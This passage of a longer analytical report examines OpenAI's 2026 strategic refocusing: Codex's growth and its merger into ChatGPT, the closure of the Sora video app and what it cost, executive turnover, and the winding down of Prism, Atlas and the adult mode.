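Simo defended the change on X after the Journal published more details. She wrote that companies go through phases of exploration and refocusing, and that when a new bet such as Codex starts to work, "it's very important to double down". Codex did keep growing, with weekly users more than doubling again by June after the fivefold rise in the first quarter. In a livestream that month, which Machine Heart's *Why OpenAI Is Merging ChatGPT and Codex Overnight* summarises, OpenAI reported more than 5 million weekly users, six times as many as when the desktop app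 came out in February. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) gave the same round number on 9 July.

| Date in 2026 | Weekly Codex users | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start of January | about 0.4 million | worked back from OpenAI's March figure |
| Early February | about 0.8 million | worked back from the June figure |
| End of March | over 2 million | OpenAI |
| June | over 5 million | Machine Heart |
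| 9 July | over 5 million | OpenAI |

Growth may have slowed between June and July, or rounding may have obscured an increase. Codex's 5 million users were only about 0.6% of the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Codex was still part of the strategy because businesses pay well for such a tool and because of who was starting to use it.

In March The Decoder guessed that work other than coding made up a low single-digit share of Codex's use. In June OpenAI said that about 20% of users were knowledge workers, such as analysts and marketers, and that their number was growing three times as fast as that of developers. This is consistent with the July announcement, which said that more than 1 million people were using Codex for work outside software. The March guess was about share of use and the later figures count people, so the rise was probably less steep than it looks. But if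 office workers were adopting a tool designed for programmers, an easier version might appeal to many of the people who already had ChatGPT.

### Brockman's case for concentrating on language models

Simo's argument was commercial. Brockman gave Kantrowitz a technical one that would apply even to a company with no plans to sell shares.

Brockman began with an old dispute about how far a model trained mainly on text can go. "I think we have definitively answered that question," he said, arguing that such models, which include OpenAI's GPT models, would lead to AGI. He described the Sora models, which OpenAI builds very differently, as a different branch of the technology. Advances in one branch do not automatically improve the other, so each needs its own experiments and its own share of the chips. Demand for every model already exceeded the supply of compute, and Brockman said that keeping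 both branches going was too hard.

OpenAI kept investing in its image generator, which supports this account. People made pictures in ChatGPT for much the same reasons that they made clips in Sora, so a simple loss of interest in creative tools would have put both at risk. Brockman explained the investment by saying that the image generator uses the GPT architecture, so work on the main models also helps it. He said the same of speech.

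He applied similar reasoning to the software around the models. A model needs a harness, the program that gives it files and context, lets it use tools and carries out the actions it chooses. OpenAI had built several slightly different harnesses for its products and now wanted a single one, with small additions for fields such as law and finance where customers needed them.

Brockman argued against spreading effort by saying, "The sum of random vectors is zero." A vector has a length and a direction. In this analogy, teams that each pull in their own direction tend to cancel each other out, and the company goes nowhere. Random vectors do sum to zero on average, but the sum of any one set of equal-length vectors is typically about as long as the square root of their number. Thirty teams pulling at random would therefore move a company about as far as five or six teams pulling together, so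 most of their effort would still be wasted.

The comparison assumes that the leaders know which way to go. If they don't, aligning every team could take the company far in the wrong direction. Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by committing to text models, and Brockman answered "absolutely, yes". He thought a laboratory had to make a bet anyway, and said OpenAI had started with one. Jerry Tworek, who left in January to look beyond the current design of language models, would presumably have made a different bet.

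### Evans's objection

Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, doubted that the leaders did know. In his newsletter of 22 March, Evans (2026) listed what OpenAI had tried in the previous year, including two app platforms, a browser, a social video app, a device designed with Jony Ive, medical research and advertising. He saw these as experiments meant "to find something more durable than a commodity model".

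Evans thinks the best AI models are becoming commodities, products that buyers can get from several sellers without caring much which one they choose, even though the models are extremely hard to make. On that view, OpenAI needs something customers can't easily replace, and a better model won't be enough because competitors will improve theirs too. He added that nobody yet knew what the right product for business users would look like. Dropping the experiments might save compute but still leave OpenAI not knowing what that product should be.

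Some of the later evidence supports him. A person familiar with the finances told the Financial Times in August that most of OpenAI's recent growth came from GPT-5.6, a model released five weeks earlier. Customers who came for a better model can also leave when a competitor offers one. When GPT-5.6 came out, the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto said he would use it and Anthropic's Fable for different things, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch*.

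Still, the same launch suggests that "commodity" is too strong a word. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, thought OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had moved far ahead of everyone else's. When a market has only two good sellers, both have some power over prices.

OpenAI's leaders also had candidates for a lasting advantage, even if they did not describe them that way. One was compute. In April OpenAI told investors that it had secured access to 8 gigawatts of capacity, a level it said Anthropic would not reach until the end of 2027. A person involved in that effort told the Financial Times: "even if our model is less good, we can just serve it". (OpenAI could have more chips than its rival and still be short of them, since it was trying to serve far more people.)

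Another was the personal assistant. If ChatGPT has a customer's past conversations, calendar and email, the customer would have to start again with a competitor's assistant that has none of them. This is a better reply to Evans than Brockman's vectors, but it depends on people trusting one company with all that data. Evans was right that OpenAI had stopped several searches before finding what it was looking for. It is less clear that the company had any reason to expect success from a social video app or a browser, since by most accounts neither had kept a large audience.

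OpenAI's investors were just as divided. One large shareholder told the Financial Times that the company had too many bets and could not "compete on 30 different fronts". Others worried about Google, whose competition had prompted the code red and was still a problem when OpenAI turned its attention to Anthropic. According to figures from the web analytics company SimilarWeb, cited in The Next Web's May article, ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites had fallen from 86.7% to 64.5% in a year, while Gemini's had risen from 5.7% to 21.5%.

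### From a "superapp" to ChatGPT Work

On 20 March The Decoder cited another Journal report that OpenAI would combine ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas web browser in one desktop "superapp". Anthropic already had a desktop app that combined its chatbot, Claude Code and Cowork.

Codex was to be the foundation of the merged app. In *Inside OpenAI's super app plan* (Heath, 2026), Sottiaux predicted that within six months agents would change all office work as they had changed programming. Alexander Embiricos, who led the Codex product, wanted to bring the agent to ChatGPT's users without making them learn anything: "No modes for us. That is the goal." A mode here is a setting, such as chatting or coding, that the user has to choose before starting.

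In April, Brockman said OpenAI would first make the Codex app easier for non-programmers to use, because they kept running into errors that only a developer would understand. The other parts would follow over the next couple of months. OpenAI kept roughly to that timetable. On 9 July it merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app, announced the end of Atlas as a separate browser, and released GPT-5.6 and an agent called ChatGPT Work.

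ChatGPT Work takes a goal and tries to produce the finished thing, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck, a document or a small website. OpenAI suggests starting with a familiar job, like working out why a department missed its monthly budget. A typical task goes like this:

1. The user connects the programs where the information is, such as Slack, Google Drive or a sales database, and describes the result they want.
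2. The agent breaks the job into smaller steps and works through them, for hours if necessary. On a desktop computer it can also open local files, browse the web, and click and type in other programs.
3. The user can watch its progress, change its instructions and approve important actions. For some actions that involve connected tools, another OpenAI model checks the action before the agent carries it out.
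4. The user can schedule the job to run again, for example every Monday or whenever a certain kind of message arrives.

Long tasks count against a customer's allowance under the same rules as Codex, and they use more of it than a conversation does. Customers who use the most compute therefore reach their limits sooner or pay for more, which matters for a company short of chips.

OpenAI says its finance team cut the monthly closing of its accounts from days to hours, but it published no measurements of how often the agent gets such work wrong. The Decoder found it hard to tell what was new, since ChatGPT or Codex could already run scheduled tasks, use plugins and operate a computer. It compared the launch to Anthropic's move from Claude Code to Cowork and to OpenAI's 2023 attempt at ChatGPT plugins. Brockman has said those plugins failed because the models weren't ready.

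The merger was also less complete than the slogan implied. The new app offered Chat, Work and Codex as separate choices, which were effectively modes, and OpenAI kept the old desktop program available as "ChatGPT Classic". OpenAI had merged the organisations more thoroughly than the products. eWeek reports that it had combined the two product teams and their compute, so ChatGPT and Codex no longer had to compete for chips.

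### Who ran the change

Simo led this plan for only a few weeks after announcing it. In early April she took medical leave for a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition that affects heart rate and blood flow. In a note to staff, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*, she said she had postponed tests and treatment to avoid missing a day of work, and had "pushed a little too far".

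Brockman took over the product teams in her absence. He was already leading work on the superapp, and the arrangement became permanent in May. OpenAI said that Simo had worked with him on the reorganisation and would return. On 9 July, the day ChatGPT Work came out, Simo announced that she would become a part-time adviser because her recovery was taking longer than she had hoped. Brockman, Friar and Jason Kwon divided her duties, according to The Next Web's *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job*, which found no sign of a dispute.

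Two people close to OpenAI told the Financial Times in August that she was still in touch with staff almost every day, and one thought she was still directing things from behind the scenes. OpenAI said she was doing the advisory job as planned.

Leadership of the business side changed almost as often. When Simo went on leave, Brad Lightcap stepped down as chief operating officer to work on "special projects", including a possible joint venture with private equity firms to distribute OpenAI's technology. Dresser, a former chief executive of Slack who had joined in December, took on most of his duties in addition to her own. Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, stepped down in the same reshuffle to recover from cancer.

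Lightcap left OpenAI altogether in the second week of August, and Dresser announced her departure the same week. Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) reports that Dali Rajic, president of the security company Wiz, would replace her. Hinchliffe (2026) places Dresser, Simo and Rouch among the experienced executives, many of them women, whom OpenAI had hired to turn a research organisation into a commercial one. None of the executives who had run products, sales, operations and marketing in March still held the same job, though Friar was still finance chief.

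By then Brockman controlled Codex and the consumer and business products, while Altman spent more of his time on the IPO and the company's general direction, according to the podcast discussion *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*. Brockman carried out most of the refocusing, but the reports that credit it to Altman don't mention him.

### Strategy or exhaustion

Axios judged that the August exits had more to do with strategy than with the usual movement of talent between AI companies. One of its sources said Brockman was building a team to overtake Anthropic among business customers. Another called the departures a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

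That second description fits some of the cases badly. Simo and Rouch left their jobs because they were ill. In July, Dresser's last full month, annualised revenue from businesses rose 32%, while OpenAI's total rose a little over 20%. At those rates, businesses would have reached half of revenue by the end of July if they had supplied about 46% at the end of June, so TIME's report that they overtook consumers that month is quite believable. GPT-5.6 also came out in July, so the growth may owe more to the model than to Dresser. But it is hard to call the result a failure, and Axios's own August report said she had helped OpenAI catch up with the competition.

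Lightcap's case looks more like a planned removal. People inside OpenAI told the Financial Times that they had noticed executives moving to new or vaguely defined posts and then leaving. Lightcap was one example, and the former product chief Kevin Weil was another. But the timing would also fit if Lightcap had already decided to leave and was handing over his work. He had been at OpenAI since 2018 and left to start something new.

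OpenAI had reorganised nearly six times that year by mid-August, according to the Financial Times. Two people said that employees were exhausted and frustrated by the changes, and saw OpenAI's purchase of their shares as a chance to leave. Some had sold more than $10 million worth. People close to the company also described growing worry that it was not taking safety seriously enough. TechCentral.ie's *Departure of OpenAI top executives causes unrest among investors ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that a "pressure cooker" culture was blamed for the turnover in senior management.

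These accounts conflict with those of Axios's sources less than they seem to, because Axios was asking why executives left and the Financial Times was asking how the changes felt to the people who stayed. A deliberate plan can exhaust a workforce, particularly when its focus moves from ChatGPT to business software to a merged product within six months. Both outlets relied on a small number of unnamed sources. People who welcomed Brockman's rise had reason to describe the changes as strategy, and tired employees had just as much reason to describe them as chaos.

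OpenAI described the recent executive departures as part of streamlining its organisation before the IPO, according to 凤凰网's summary of the Financial Times article. A large shareholder thought this normal, since a company about to list has to know who its core team is, but the turnover worried other investors. The product cuts have no explanation from OpenAI that mentions the IPO. The recorded reasons for the March change of strategy are Anthropic's success and the shortage of compute. Insiders cited by The New York Times also mentioned the coming IPO, but as the setting in which OpenAI had to become more disciplined about its competitors.

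## The closure of the Sora video app

Eight days after the Wall Street Journal reported Simo's speech about side quests, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app was less than six months old. The closure is a good case for comparing the possible motives because reporters obtained figures for the app's users and losses.

### From research model to social app

Most later accounts draw on *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation that traces Sora to Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles. The two researchers joined OpenAI in early 2023 to build models that could simulate the physical world by generating video from text. OpenAI showed the first Sora model in February 2024 and released it to the public that December.

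OpenAI released the app on 30 September 2025 with its second Sora model, Sora 2. *Sora 2 is here* (2025) said that the new model followed the laws of physics more closely than earlier models. If a prompt asked for a basket and the shot missed, an earlier model might move the ball into the hoop anyway, while Sora 2 would show it bouncing off the backboard. The Sora team wanted this accuracy because it believed that models able to simulate the world would help AI systems act in it. The team presented the app as something people could enjoy in the meantime.

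Users typed a description and received a 10-second clip a few minutes later. They could also record their face and voice once and put themselves, or friends who had given permission, into any scene. OpenAI offered the app free, by invitation, in the United States and Canada. It planned to charge only for extra videos when demand exceeded the available compute.

Peebles said the app passed one million downloads in less than five days, faster than ChatGPT had, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's TikTok of AI slop hit one million downloads faster than ChatGPT*. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* cites estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures that monthly downloads peaked at 3.2 million in November, then fell to 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January.

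Some employees had disliked the idea from the start. They thought an app built around engagement would hurt OpenAI's brand, or worried about letting the public make realistic fake videos. Others saw on an internal dashboard how large a share of OpenAI's chips went to Sora, and were surprised. But the Sora team had complained that it had too few resources. Both groups may have been right, because video uses so much computing power that a large allocation can still be too small.

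### The agreement with Disney

In December 2025 Disney announced a three-year agreement with OpenAI. It would let Sora's users make short videos using any of more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, but not actors' likenesses or voices. Disney would show a selection of the videos on its streaming service, Disney+. Disney would also build products on OpenAI's models, give ChatGPT to its employees and invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

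According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), OpenAI would pay Disney for the characters entirely in warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI could train its models on Disney's films. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* lists permission to do so among the terms, but when the companies announced the deal, 92.9 The Wave reported that the agreement prohibited it.

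The announcement depended on further contracts and board approvals, and the companies never completed the transaction. No money changed hands, according to the Reuters story published as BusinessWorld's *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney*. Disney therefore had no investment to write off, but it did lose several things it had been counting on:

- Short Sora videos for Disney+, which its chief executive, Bob Iger, had told investors in February to expect soon.
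- A business version of Sora, already in a pilot, that its staff could have used for marketing and special effects without giving OpenAI access to the work.
- A working example of a company paying to use its characters in AI. Disney had sent Google a legal demand over copyright the day before it announced the OpenAI deal.
- A stake in OpenAI. If Disney had bought at the $500 billion valuation implied by the autumn restructuring, its $1 billion would have been worth nearly $1.5 billion on paper after the March funding round. The purchase price is an assumption.

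Disney had little warning of the closure. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that teams from both companies met to work on a Sora project on the evening of Monday 23 March, and that Disney's team heard the news 30 minutes after the meeting. Jin and Toonkel report that many Disney executives found out less than an hour before Tuesday's announcement. Both accounts can be true if the people in the meeting heard first and many of their superiors heard only the next day. Some of OpenAI's Sora staff heard on Tuesday morning, a day after the company published a post about Sora's safety standards.

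Reuters reported at the time that the companies were still discussing other ways to work together. By 29 March, the Journal described the relationship as effectively dormant, and Disney was talking to more than a dozen other partners about AI tools.

### The closure and Spud

OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026. It shut down the app and website on 26 April and set 24 September as the end date for developers' API access. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI told users to export their videos before it permanently deleted them. Customers could spend unused credits on Codex.

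OpenAI was preparing its next major family of models, code-named Spud. According to the newsletter Sources, Spud had finished pretraining by the day of the announcement, and Altman expected a "very strong model" within a few weeks. Jin and Toonkel report that OpenAI needed more computing power for the coding and business products that would run on Spud. The chips freed by closing Sora were therefore mainly for serving customers rather than for training the new model.

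The Sora researchers had also been about to train a new video model for use inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI worked out the cost and cancelled the run. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* refers to cancelled "training runs", but the Journal describes only one.

### What $1 million a day meant per user

A person familiar with the matter told the Journal that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day. The Journal also cites Similarweb data showing that worldwide users peaked at about a million soon after launch and later fell below 500,000.

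A loss of $1 million a day across 500,000 users is $2 per user per day, or $60 over a 30-day month. The cheaper ChatGPT subscription that included Sora 2 cost $20 a month, so on these figures OpenAI would have lost money on a daily user even if the whole subscription had gone towards Sora.

That comparison depends on whether the Journal's figure is for daily, weekly or monthly users, which the Journal doesn't specify. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* calls them daily active users, which is probably right. Appfigures counted 1.2 million new downloads in January, so a figure below 500,000 can hardly be a monthly count. Two other estimates also fit a daily count. Fast Company Middle East cites slightly more than a million weekly users in early 2026, and Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* (2026) cites an estimate of 4.7 million monthly users in March from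 the research firm Sensor Tower.

| People counted | Users | Loss per user per month |
|---|---|---|
| Those using Sora on a given day, after the decline (Jin and Toonkel; daily count assumed) | 500,000 | $60 |
| Those using it in a given week (Fast Company Middle East) | about 1 million | about $30 |
| Those using it in a given month (Bloomberg) | 4.7 million | about $6 |

The $60 figure therefore applies to someone who used Sora every day. Most people used it less, and the average monthly user cost OpenAI far less than the price of a subscription, but most users probably paid nothing. To cover a loss of $30 million a month, OpenAI would have needed 1.5 million people, almost a third of the app's monthly users, to buy a $20 subscription just for Sora. Only about one in eighteen ChatGPT users subscribed.

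In-app purchases were tiny by comparison, totaling $1.4 million from the launch to late January, or less than $12,000 a day, according to ForkLog, which used Appfigures data. That figure excludes ChatGPT subscriptions, which supplied most of Sora's revenue, and outsiders can't tell how many people subscribed because of Sora.

The calculation is also uncertain because the loss figure comes from one unnamed person, may not date from the same weeks as the user count, and may include salaries or training as well as the cost of making clips. If the app was losing the same amount at its peak of one million users, it lost $1 per user per day.

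Sacra's *OpenAI reallocates GPUs to coding and enterprise* gives a much higher estimate, $15 million a day for compute, and says a 10-second clip took about 40 minutes of chip time. Assuming a chip costs $2 to $3 an hour, each clip cost $1.30 to $2, and $15 million would have paid for at least 7.5 million clips a day. That is more than seven per user at the peak, when the free allowance was about five. One million dollars would have paid for 500,000 to 750,000 clips, or one or two for each remaining daily user, which is much more plausible.

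### Why OpenAI closed it

OpenAI attributed the closure to limited compute. "We just are facing a lack of compute," Friar told CNBC, as quoted in The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*. She added that leaving video was "not a 'never'". Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* reports that Altman said "we need to concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies.

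A shortage of chips is a different problem from high running costs. A company might close a product that loses $365 million a year even if it has plenty of chips, while a shortage might lead it to close a profitable product if another could earn more from the same hardware.

The chip shortage fits this case better. Sora's yearly loss was less than 1% of the $45 billion in cash that OpenAI expected to burn in 2026. Closing the app would not by itself have reduced the bill for chips OpenAI had already bought or rented, since they cost about the same whether they generate clips or code. OpenAI could gain only by using them for something more valuable, and it made the change just as it was preparing Spud for customers. The API's end date fits this explanation a little less well, because developers could keep using scarce chips for six months after the announcement. But they paid by volume and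 needed time to change their software.

The Decoder wrote that falling use was probably the deciding factor, and noted that Altman had said at the launch that OpenAI would drop the app if it didn't satisfy users. The decline helps explain why OpenAI closed Sora rather than something more popular. It can't explain why the company also gave up the business version, which was weeks from release, or video inside ChatGPT, since neither had had a chance to lose users.

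Competition may explain more of the closure. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the best version of Sora 2 ranked 19th on a public leaderboard, well behind models from Google, xAI and two Chinese developers. Kling, a Chinese rival, had 7.8 million monthly users even before the announcement. OpenAI would have needed another expensive training run to catch up.

Copyright and reputation are harder to dismiss as reasons for the closure, but the evidence for them is circumstantial. At launch, OpenAI let users include copyrighted characters unless the owners asked it not to. The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2* (2025) reports that Stanford law professor Mark Lemley warned that the company was exposing itself to lawsuits. OpenAI removed Martin Luther King Jr.'s likeness after his estate complained about fake videos of him. Axios pointed out that closing Sora removed a category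 of legal and safety risk before an IPO.

That benefited OpenAI, but it probably didn't cause the decision. The worst disputes came in the autumn, and OpenAI responded by giving studios and performers more control and then signing a licence with Disney. ChatGPT's image generator could also imitate well-known fictional worlds under a similar policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025), and OpenAI kept that product and continued to invest in it.

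The link to the IPO comes from journalists. Fortune (2026) described the closure as part of an effort to contain spending before a possible listing. Jin and Toonkel write that executives looked at Sora more critically as budgets tightened ahead of the IPO, but they don't attribute that connection to anyone at OpenAI. The connection is plausible, and OpenAI may also have wanted to reassure private investors, who completed a $122 billion funding round a week after the announcement. But Sora was unpopular and used chips that OpenAI badly wanted for Spud, so the company would have had good reason to close it even without plans to list.

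### Whether ChatGPT kept video

It was briefly unclear how much OpenAI was giving up. The company first posted a goodbye to "Sora", then changed the wording to "the Sora app", which suggested that the model might survive elsewhere. The Hollywood Reporter said that OpenAI still planned to add video to ChatGPT, while The Information said the company had shelved the idea. IBTimes UK reported that the model would remain part of OpenAI's wider product range.

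These reports may partly reflect a change of plan. According to Jin and Toonkel, OpenAI first planned to keep selling video through ChatGPT but later decided to abandon it. The Decoder updated its article to cite an internal memo confirming that Sora would not come to ChatGPT because OpenAI needed the compute for its main priorities. The claim that the model remained available was true only of the API, and only until September. By November, OpenAI was sending visitors from its old Sora 2 page to ChatGPT's image generator.

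### The surviving research and a possible return

OpenAI kept the research team. A spokesperson told Engadget that the team would continue to study world simulation "to advance robotics" (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). A world model predicts how a scene will change, including in response to an action. With a good enough model, a robot could practise picking up a glass thousands of times in simulation before touching a real glass. In the memo, which The Information obtained, OpenAI gave the team the long-term goal of "automating the physical economy".

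This was close to what the Sora team had said it wanted in 2025, so the researchers kept much of their original purpose despite losing their product. It also complicates Brockman's argument that OpenAI could not keep both branches of the technology going, because the company was still pursuing the second branch as research. OpenAI has not said how much compute the team kept. Peebles, who had led Sora, soon left.

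Peebles may regain access to Sora through a new company. In October 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating to let the company adapt the model and sell it to filmmakers as software or a service. Peebles had founded it with Jeffrey Katzenberg, a veteran Hollywood executive, and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. According to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, OpenAI would receive shares in the startup. The two sides had not settled whether the startup would get Sora's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which developers usually guard closely. Such a deal could give OpenAI a share of a video business without using its own chips, but the reported terms don't cover who would supply the computing power.

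## The science team, the Atlas browser and other projects stopped, merged or kept

On 17 April 2026, Bill Peebles announced that he was leaving OpenAI, less than four weeks after the company said it would close Sora. Kevin Weil and Srinivas Narayanan announced their exits the same day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) refers to both Peebles, who led Sora, and Weil, who had been chief product officer before he ran OpenAI for Science, a unit that worked on AI for researchers. Narayanan was chief technology officer for business applications, according to Fortune (2026).

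The narrower strategy explains the exits of Peebles and Weil fairly well, since OpenAI had closed Peebles's app and was breaking up Weil's unit. It is a poor explanation for Narayanan's exit, because OpenAI was moving people and chips into business software. Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales, also left that growing part of the company in June, five months after rejoining OpenAI.

### OpenAI for Science and Prism

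Weil announced OpenAI for Science in September 2025. Its best-known product was Prism, an online editor for scientific papers that OpenAI released on 27 January 2026. Many mathematicians and physicists write their papers in LaTeX, a typesetting system. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Prism combines LaTeX editor, reference manager, and GPT-5.2 in one tool* reports that OpenAI built Prism from Crixet, a LaTeX platform it had bought. The company added its GPT-5.2 model, which could read the whole paper, search for related work and turn a photograph of handwritten equations into LaTeX.

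Prism was free, with no limit on projects or collaborators, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* (2026). It therefore used OpenAI's chips without earning anything directly, although the company planned to add it to its ChatGPT plans for businesses and universities.

Less than three months after the launch, WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company* reported that OpenAI was ending Prism and moving its team of roughly ten people to Codex. Weil wrote that OpenAI for Science was "being decentralized into other research teams". According to Quartz (2026), a spokesperson said the company was moving the science work into the groups that develop its models, products and infrastructure. The size of the rest of the OpenAI for Science unit is unclear.

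OpenAI is unlikely to have done this to save on staff, since ten salaries hardly matter at its scale. Codex was a natural place for the team because OpenAI had already built the coding agent into Prism, as Neowin's *OpenAI's Prism update adds Codex CLI for end-to-end research automation* describes. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* links the move to the plan for a single "super app".

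Prism lasted much longer than the April reports suggested. About a month later, OpenAI's *Troubleshooting and Getting Help in Prism* still offered it to anyone with a personal ChatGPT account. It also listed access for business customers and a connection to Git, the system programmers use to track changes, as planned, but this information may have been left over from the winter. OpenAI has since set 1 January 2027 as the closing date. It will then delete users' projects, according to 窓の杜's *OpenAI、科学論文執筆環境「Prism」を2027年1月1日で終了* (2026), a Japanese report that also mentions a guide for moving to Codex. Prism was still running in early December 2026.

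### What happened to the science

OpenAI kept releasing products for scientists after it broke up the unit. On 28 August it introduced Rosalind Workbench, a set of life science tools in ChatGPT. *No. 024* (Torres, 2026) describes molecular viewers, tools for comparing genetic sequences, and GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for biochemistry, genomics and chemistry. In November the company started a science blog and offered 200,000 researchers free access to its best models, according to its science news page, *Science*.

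On the same page, OpenAI announced a result in mathematical physics, a candidate for a definition of the Standard Model on a lattice. The Standard Model is the theory of the known particles and every force except gravity, and a lattice is a grid of points that stands in for continuous space and time. Physicists want such a definition because it would let them calculate things that their usual approximations miss. OpenAI also described how GPT-6 Astra had helped turn the idea into a detailed proof.

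GPT-6 Astra is a general model, which supports the spokesperson's explanation. If the model that answers office workers' questions can also help with a proof in physics, the people improving it are already doing much of a science team's work. Rosalind is weaker support, since a separate science unit would be expected to build a specialised model with its own tools. But OpenAI put Rosalind inside ChatGPT, whereas Prism had its own website.

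Weil's next company suggests that general models may fall short in drug chemistry. Warp Sciences, which he launched in October with $215 million, is building an automated laboratory for the field (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*). Its chemists will wear cameras and pressure-sensing gloves to record their experiments as training data. Weil said that AI was already changing mathematics and software engineering, but that drug chemistry depended on experiments and "the models need to see that data". Proofs can be written and checked on a computer, so OpenAI may have found mathematics easier than chemistry to pursue without a science unit.

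Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief and one of the three executives who reviewed its projects in the spring, is an individual investor in Warp. Her investment makes a bitter split over the science work less likely, but it doesn't show that she opposed breaking up Weil's unit. She could consider a project a good private investment without thinking it should get OpenAI's chips.

The free access for researchers had a commercial use. If each of the 200,000 had bought a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have earned $4 million a month, though many would probably not have paid. In August, Anthropic had opened a programme for up to 10,000 lead researchers, with free standard accounts and premium ones at $15 a month. Torres notes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all had products for scientists by September. Within five months of deciding to disperse its science unit, OpenAI was also competing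 with these two rivals in the science market.

### The Atlas browser

Atlas was a web browser with ChatGPT built in and an agent that could carry out tasks on websites. OpenAI announced on 9 July 2026 that Atlas would stop working on 9 August. Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* objected to a social media post that listed Atlas as "dead" along with Sora, because OpenAI had been planning since March to combine the browser with ChatGPT and Codex.

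ChatGPT now has most of Atlas's features. According to The Next Web (2026), the new desktop app has a browser with tabs, downloads and saved passwords, and agents can use a separate browser on OpenAI's servers. On 25 August, OpenAI added the ability to finish tasks on some websites that require the user to sign in, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026).

Still, the change was a loss for people who used Atlas as their everyday browser. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* told them to export their bookmarks and warned that their history and open tabs might not transfer. It also said that browsers need constant security maintenance, which is a good reason to drop one that few people use.

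OpenAI recommended its Chrome extension to people who wanted help while browsing elsewhere. It had given up Atlas, which competed directly with Google's Chrome, in favour of a product that runs inside Chrome. The extension was probably a cheaper way to reach people, but Google controls what Chrome extensions can do.

### The shelved adult mode

In October 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. OpenAI planned the feature for December, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. On 25 March, the day after the Sora announcement, the Financial Times reported that the company had put the feature on hold indefinitely, and OpenAI confirmed this.

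The erotic version of ChatGPT was harder to build than expected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual material. When engineers added such material to the training data, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out.

Age checks were another problem. OpenAI estimated users' ages with software instead of asking everyone for identification. Reports put the error rate at about 10% or slightly higher. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* gives the most specific figures, reporting that the system mistook minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases and that 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million of them could have passed as adults. OpenAI said its error rate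 was within the normal range for the industry.

The objections came from three groups:

- OpenAI's advisory board on well-being opposed the feature unanimously. Its members worried about unhealthy emotional attachment, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". At least eight lawsuits already alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.
- Some employees asked how the feature served the company's mission. One senior employee left over it and told the Financial Times that AI shouldn't replace friends or family, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*.
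- Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", as two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper.

The Next Web thought the investors' objection might have been decisive, and the order of events gives this some support. OpenAI had only delayed the feature after the advisers objected. It stopped setting launch dates less than a week before it closed its March funding round. But the technical problems were serious enough to hold back a launch on their own.

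OpenAI itself gave two reasons for holding back the adult mode, and they don't fit together well. It said it wanted long-term research on the effects of erotic chats before deciding, which suggests a delay, but it also counted the mode among the side quests it was dropping to concentrate on productivity tools. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that the old restrictions remained in place. OpenAI has postponed the feature, and calling it cancelled is a slight overstatement.

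### Pulse, health agents and shopping

Altman's December memo also delayed the Pulse assistant and the agents for health and shopping. In March, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would no longer handle purchases. People could still ask it what to buy.

It is unclear what happened to Pulse and the health agents. Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT now do some of what a personal assistant would, and even free users can set up three, but calling them a renamed Pulse would be a guess.

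### Advertising, chips and the device

OpenAI soon resumed the advertising work it had delayed in December. Advertising suits a company short of chips because OpenAI can earn money by placing advertisements beside answers it already has to generate for free users.

Custom chips and consumer devices were both still in progress in August, according to eWeek's review of the company's strategy. Neither was likely to bring in much revenue soon. The chips are easy to justify because they could reduce OpenAI's costs and give it another source of computing power, the resource it lacked most.

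It is hard to see on revenue alone why the device outlasted the browser and the video app. OpenAI bought the hardware venture of Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, in 2025, and MacRumors (2026) lists the purchase with Sora among that year's major initiatives. Designing a device takes money and managers' attention but few AI chips until people start using it. The device might also let OpenAI reach customers without going through Apple's or Google's phones.

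### Robotics

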